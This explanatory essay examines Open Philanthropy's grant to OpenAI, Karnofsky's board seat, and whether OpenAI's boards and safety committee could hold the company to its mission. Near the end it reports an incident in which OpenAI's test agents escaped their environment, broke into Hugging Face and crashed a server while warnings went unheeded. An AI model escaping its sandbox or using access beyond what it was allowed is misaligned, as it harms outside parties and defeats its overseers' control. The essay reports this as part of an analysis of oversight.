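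When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was now a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

The foundation appears never to have renewed the grant. As of April 2024, its published account included neither a renewal nor any findings from the in-depth review it had planned for the end of the three-year term. By the time the term ended in 2020, OpenAI had become a capped-profit company with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, so another $10 million a year would have made little difference.

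### Labs as employers and experts

Karnofsky's prediction about the labs' influence has held up better than his optimism about OpenAI. He told Wiblin that one of the best things that could happen for AI safety was for people to see that it offered great jobs, and that the most desirable jobs were at the leading labs. Safety research did become a normal career there, as the labs' many conference papers show, and Karnofsky later took a job at Anthropic. One drawback is that many of the people best able to judge whether a lab is safe now depend on a lab for their salary.

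He also predicted that if transformative AI looked close, the leading labs would be "seen as the experts", and governments and others would want their advice on handling it. The 2026 debate over whether to slow AI development is a good test of this prediction. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his proposals was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

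Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The measure they suggested came from OpenAI's chief scientist. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs could easily game this measure. The leading companies were therefore proposing the rules and arguing about how to measure compliance.

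Karnofsky's prediction was right, but it left out how many people would distrust these experts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Chatbot subscribers had already sued four AI companies in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. The board seat gave the foundation access to people who had great influence over the debate but also a large commercial interest in its outcome.

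### What the money bought OpenAI

Critics attacked the grant within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Benjamin Ross Hoffman answered people who thought $30 million was a bargain because it was only 3% of OpenAI's expected $1 billion endowment. He argued that the low price was the problem, because if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a respected funder of AI safety. He thought other donors might later take the grant as a sign that giving to OpenAI was a good way to fund safety.

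Commenters objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and no trouble hiring, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's approval. They also pointed out that a pledge of $1 billion is not the same as $1 billion in the bank. Hoffman replied that if the grant was large for OpenAI, he would object instead that the foundation was expanding an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

The sums OpenAI received support this second objection. OpenAI says its nonprofit raised only about $130 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore about 23% of the total rather than 3%, and almost four-fifths of the roughly $38 million that Musk, OpenAI's most prominent backer, gave. Open Philanthropy's annual payment was about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. If that money brought dangerous AI closer, the grant could be the kind of failure that cancels out several hits.

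Moskovitz answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. He put the chance that it would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other early donors would have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI development a little. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI research lab, he had seen investors put in money because of an exciting story and small technical milestones. OpenAI would have needed to replace only $30 million, at any valuation, and he recalled that Altman had been relaxed about whether the foundation joined.

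Good evidence supports part of this. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, on Musk's 2026 lawsuit, reports that in 2017 the founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary. They considered giving Musk a majority stake and almost complete control, which he said he had expected to shrink quickly. OpenAI also found new donors in February 2018, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman increased his contribution.

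Moskovitz was less convincing when he suggested that OpenAI could have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had announced, because most of that money never came. Musk promised to keep donating when he left the board, but his total remained far below what such a pledge required. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's contributions had ended by September 2020, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

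Suppose that each $1 million spent on research had a 1% chance of producing the breakthrough OpenAI needed to attract large investors. OpenAI would have had about a 63% chance of success with $100 million, and about 73% with the foundation's extra $30 million. That gain is substantial, but it assumes nobody else would have supplied the money. If other funders would have replaced 80% of it, the gain falls to about two percentage points. These figures are invented, but the conclusion depends mostly on how much of the foundation's money others would have replaced, and OpenAI's other options make a high rate of replacement likely.

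Talented people probably did more than the grant to speed up AI. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that showed how much systems improve when developers make them larger. He had joined before the grant and was one of the safety-minded researchers whose presence made OpenAI attractive to the foundation. But by partnering with OpenAI, the foundation signaled to others who worried about AI risk that joining was respectable, and some of them worked on making its systems more powerful. Nobody can say how many would have stayed away otherwise. Hoffman's concern about endorsement was therefore more serious than his critics allowed, even though he was wrong about how little the money meant.

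In January 2023, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about grants that might do harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set important precedents, and was probably more concerned about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He denied that the grant had done net harm, but ranked it among neither the foundation's better grants nor its worse ones.

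Karnofsky had conflicting interests when he gave that answer. He had recommended the grant, which gave him a reason to defend it, but his family's stake in Anthropic gave him a reason to criticise OpenAI. His partial defence of OpenAI is therefore more credible than criticism from him would be. His lukewarm ranking is also hard to dismiss, because he had the most reason to call the grant a success.

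### How the foundation lost its seat

In 2018, Karnofsky told Wiblin that the board seat he filled belonged to Open Philanthropy, which suggested that the foundation could send someone else if he left. But in 2023 he described it to Patel as a seat "for a few years", meant to help with governance at a crucial early time. The foundation has not published the agreement or the date its right to the seat ended. Karnofsky stayed on after the grant's three-year term ran out in 2020. The right may have lapsed when the payments ended, and it was gone by the time he left in 2021.

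Karnofsky left OpenAI's board because of the ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed at the start. Around the end of 2020, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Chris Olah, another of the advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, went with them. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that the scientist who went on to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push out Sam Altman, the chief executive, and had left after they failed. If the report is right, the board, including Karnofsky, had to consider a complaint about Altman from Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's brother-in-law.

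Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* puts Karnofsky's resignation in the autumn of 2021, though the exact date is unknown, and gives his wife's role at Anthropic as the reason. He was right to leave but should have left sooner, because on this timeline he remained a director of OpenAI for months after Anthropic, the competitor his wife was building, announced itself in May.

Helen Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021. She had once advised on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy and was then director of strategy at CSET, the think tank that the foundation had paid to create. Karnofsky may well have recommended her, and she shared many of the foundation's concerns, but she did not represent it. OpenAI (2021) presented her as an expert on AI policy and mentioned Open Philanthropy only as a former employer, and nothing suggests that the foundation had a right to choose her successor.

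The most damaging criticism of the grant is that the foundation did not keep the board seat, which its own argument implied would matter most later. It wanted to be close to OpenAI so that it could respond to events ten or more years away, but its formal influence lasted three to five years. The foundation had no director of its own when the board faced its greatest crisis, two years after Karnofsky left.

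Some of this was bad luck, since nobody in 2017 could have known that Karnofsky's future wife would help found a rival. But the foundation knew that Karnofsky was about to marry into the family of a senior OpenAI researcher, and that any dispute between that researcher and OpenAI would put Karnofsky in a difficult position. It could have chosen a director without such ties, or asked for a written right to name a successor. OpenAI might have refused a permanent right, because donors to a nonprofit don't get voting shares as investors in a company do. But the foundation was supplying a third of OpenAI's budget, so a longer right was still worth asking for.

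Open Philanthropy's decision to seek influence at OpenAI was reasonable, and $30 million would have been a fair price for a lasting voice in one of the world's most important AI companies. Instead, the grant bought a few years of access, and nobody has been able to show that it did any good. It probably sped up AI development only slightly.

Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy in 2017, later joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, though not through the grant. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed him as a director and a member of its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the business's board. His qualifications were four years leading alignment research at OpenAI, founding a research centre, and testing advanced models for the American government.

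## Whether OpenAI's board could hold the company to its purpose

A seat on OpenAI's board gives its holder only as much influence as the board has over the company. When Karnofsky explained the grant to Wiblin in 2018, he relied on two premises. The first was that OpenAI was a nonprofit, so a philanthropist could join its board, which was not possible at a lab owned by Google. The second was that its leaders were committed to safety, so he expected to work with them rather than against them.

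On paper, OpenAI's directors had a lot of power in 2018. They governed a charity with no shareholders, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. In its charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Such promises are common, though, and Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes similar ones from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have very different legal structures. A promise like this restrains a company only if someone can enforce it even when enforcement is expensive.

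### The capped-profit company of 2019

By 2017, OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power and staff they needed. Altman testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that only a for-profit company could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk wanted to control that company. The other founders refused, and Altman told the court they felt no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). AGI is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

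Besides the issue of principle, Altman recalled his frustration at how Musk proposed to divide the shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors had no vote. OpenAI let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

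Fortune (2023) reported that people who provide as much capital as Microsoft did rarely accept so little control over it. Microsoft committed $1 billion in 2019 and a total of about $13 billion by 2023, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant. The board could overrule Microsoft, but Microsoft still had influence because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers and could not operate without its support. The board's main protection was that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the directors would decide when OpenAI had built it.

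Karnofsky was one of five directors from outside the company when OpenAI announced this structure, so he shares responsibility for it. There is little public evidence of what he argued or how he voted, but his later comments suggest that he approved. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that he "used to be really into these kind of weird governance structures". Five years before the interview, he had doubted whether much of the other work on AI risk was achieving anything or was even beneficial. Governance had seemed more solid to him because it was hard to reverse.

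### Five days in November 2023

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the other six could not agree on replacements, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. The four members who voted to remove him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET.

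On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as board chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

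Investors and senior staff spent Saturday pressing the board to bring Altman back. Talks failed on Sunday. The board then replaced Murati, who wanted Altman to return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.

On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees trusted Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

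Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

Messages in *‘Strong, strong no’* (2026) show that Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board. He sent Nadella a proposal he called "bullshit" and asked whether Microsoft could accept it. Nadella asked to speak to Summers that night. Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI's directors, but it helped choose the people who would oversee Altman.

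### What Altman and the directors said afterwards

The directors complained mainly about a lack of information. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She called this one example of a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. If she is right, then long before the crisis the board had less power in practice than on paper, because directors can't overrule decisions they don't know about.

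Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI's staff had also thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a kind of model the company already offered to developers. Its success surprised them, so the failure to warn the board looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time. But the directors of a charity dedicated to safe AI should have known that it was about to release a chatbot to the public.

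OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had given him no chance to respond. Altman apologised for his part in one dispute, saying he should have treated a former director "with more grace and care".

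A board that can't trust its chief executive can't oversee safety, even if no particular product prompted the dismissal, so OpenAI went too far when it later cited the review as evidence that safety was not the issue. The criticism of the directors' methods is more convincing, because Sutskever later testified that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. Nadella told the court that he had been unable to get a straight answer from the board, and called the episode "amateur city", according to California Insider. He had a large investment to protect, but the directors' silence gave staff and investors little reason to support them.

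### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's need for money kept growing. Investors who supplied $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but lost control of the business.

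Twelve former employees sought to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them called the charter and mission "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain, that its mission would not change, and that Anthropic and xAI already had the same structure. Anthropic had that legal form, but xAI had dropped it by May 2024, as CNBC later reported from Nevada records. Neither company had begun as a charity that held its assets for the public.

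That difference gave two state attorneys general power over the deal. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to abandon its first plan. They accepted a revised plan in October 2025.

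Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the first plan, compared the three arrangements in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded a week later.

| | Structure before the deal | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board manages it | The nonprofit is only a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors |
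| Mission or profit | The mission comes first | The mission has no clear priority | Only the mission counts on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly 10% to 20% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| AGI | The nonprofit governs it, and Microsoft has no rights to it | Not mentioned | The company can sell it, and Microsoft has rights until 2032 |

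The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also dismiss them, as can two-thirds of the other shareholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director. The nonprofit's board can give up its special shares, but must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

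The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal. At the end of 2025, it held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Whether this was a fair exchange for the old profit caps depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with an average cap of 20 times their investment, so that the first $200 billion of profit went to them. If profits reached $200 billion, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the caps and $52 billion from a flat 26% share. At $1 trillion, it would receive $800 billion under the caps and $260 billion from the flat share. The nonprofit does better under the caps if profits exceed about $270 billion.

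These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many more shares the Foundation could receive. But the nonprofit clearly gained money it can spend sooner and gave up much of its claim on the profits from extreme success, the case its founders designed the caps for.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a federal court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board, and direct $150 billion in damages to charity. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

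The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI had argued that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control the company himself. Musk owned a competitor, which made his motives suspect but did not refute his complaint. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

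Musk had three years to sue and sued in 2024, so the jury must have thought the relevant facts were available to him by 2021. Karnofsky was still a director for most of that year, so if the move towards profit was a betrayal, it was already visible while he was on the board.

### Whether any board could have done better

The events of November 2023 suggest that directors can't restrain a company whose staff and investors oppose them. The four directors were not legally obliged to give in. But if they had held out, most of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and had no charitable purpose. The board's most powerful sanction might therefore have moved the work outside any nonprofit's control.

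The directors also made their own position much worse. They could have commissioned an inquiry, found a successor who would stand by the decision, and given employees their evidence. They kept their plans secret because they feared that Altman would organise resistance, and the speed of his return suggests this fear was justified. But they could still have explained the decision after dismissing him. Better preparation would have improved their chances, although Microsoft's offer of jobs and the upcoming share sale would have made success unlikely.

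An Open Philanthropy representative on OpenAI's board would probably not have changed the outcome. The four directors already had the votes but lacked support outside the boardroom. Karnofsky would have been an especially poor choice to supply it, since his wife was president of a rival that stood to gain from OpenAI's collapse.

The board has had more success with smaller decisions. When the 2025 deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some, testifying that his committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring,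 called this encouraging but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Delaying a product hurts a company far less than losing its chief executive, so these cases don't show that the committee would prevail in a serious dispute.

A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

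Anthropic and Meta have had similar, apparently less serious incidents. OpenAI gave its safety committee oversight of the investigation but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee can halt a release, but its part-time members depend on the company to tell them when something is wrong, which is the same weakness Toner described. There is no public sign that they have their own staff. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

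The directors' other commitments make it harder for them to be independent. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from late 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Kolter and Christiano, whose appointment met a condition of the 2025 deal six weeks before the deadline. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when the deal closed and had a personal stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months later.

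Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He said he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took the problem, but asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

Some employees also see the committee as a check on management. Later in 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who appealed to the committee in an open letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They were defending their own conduct and gave only their side of the dispute, but their warning matters because the committee has no staff of its own and needs employees willing to bring it bad news.

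Nonprofit control has therefore survived in a weaker form, in large part because of the attorneys general. Karnofsky was right that OpenAI's nonprofit status gave a philanthropist an unusual opening. That status later gave the attorneys general their authority, which has outlasted the foundation's board seat. His confidence in OpenAI's leaders looks less justified, since a co-founder and three outside directors decided they could not trust the chief executive, though one of them soon changed his mind.

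Wiblin asked Karnofsky in 2025 whether he had become disillusioned with clever governance structures. Karnofsky replied that he was "less positive on it than I was", because such structures can fail in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash. He still thought they were worth trying. He described Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will gradually gain the power to appoint most of the company's directors, as an experiment that guaranteed nothing.

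OpenAI is now preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027. The Foundation's right to appoint directors depends on its special shares. The board that decides whether to keep those shares has 11 members, nine of whom also owe duties to the company.
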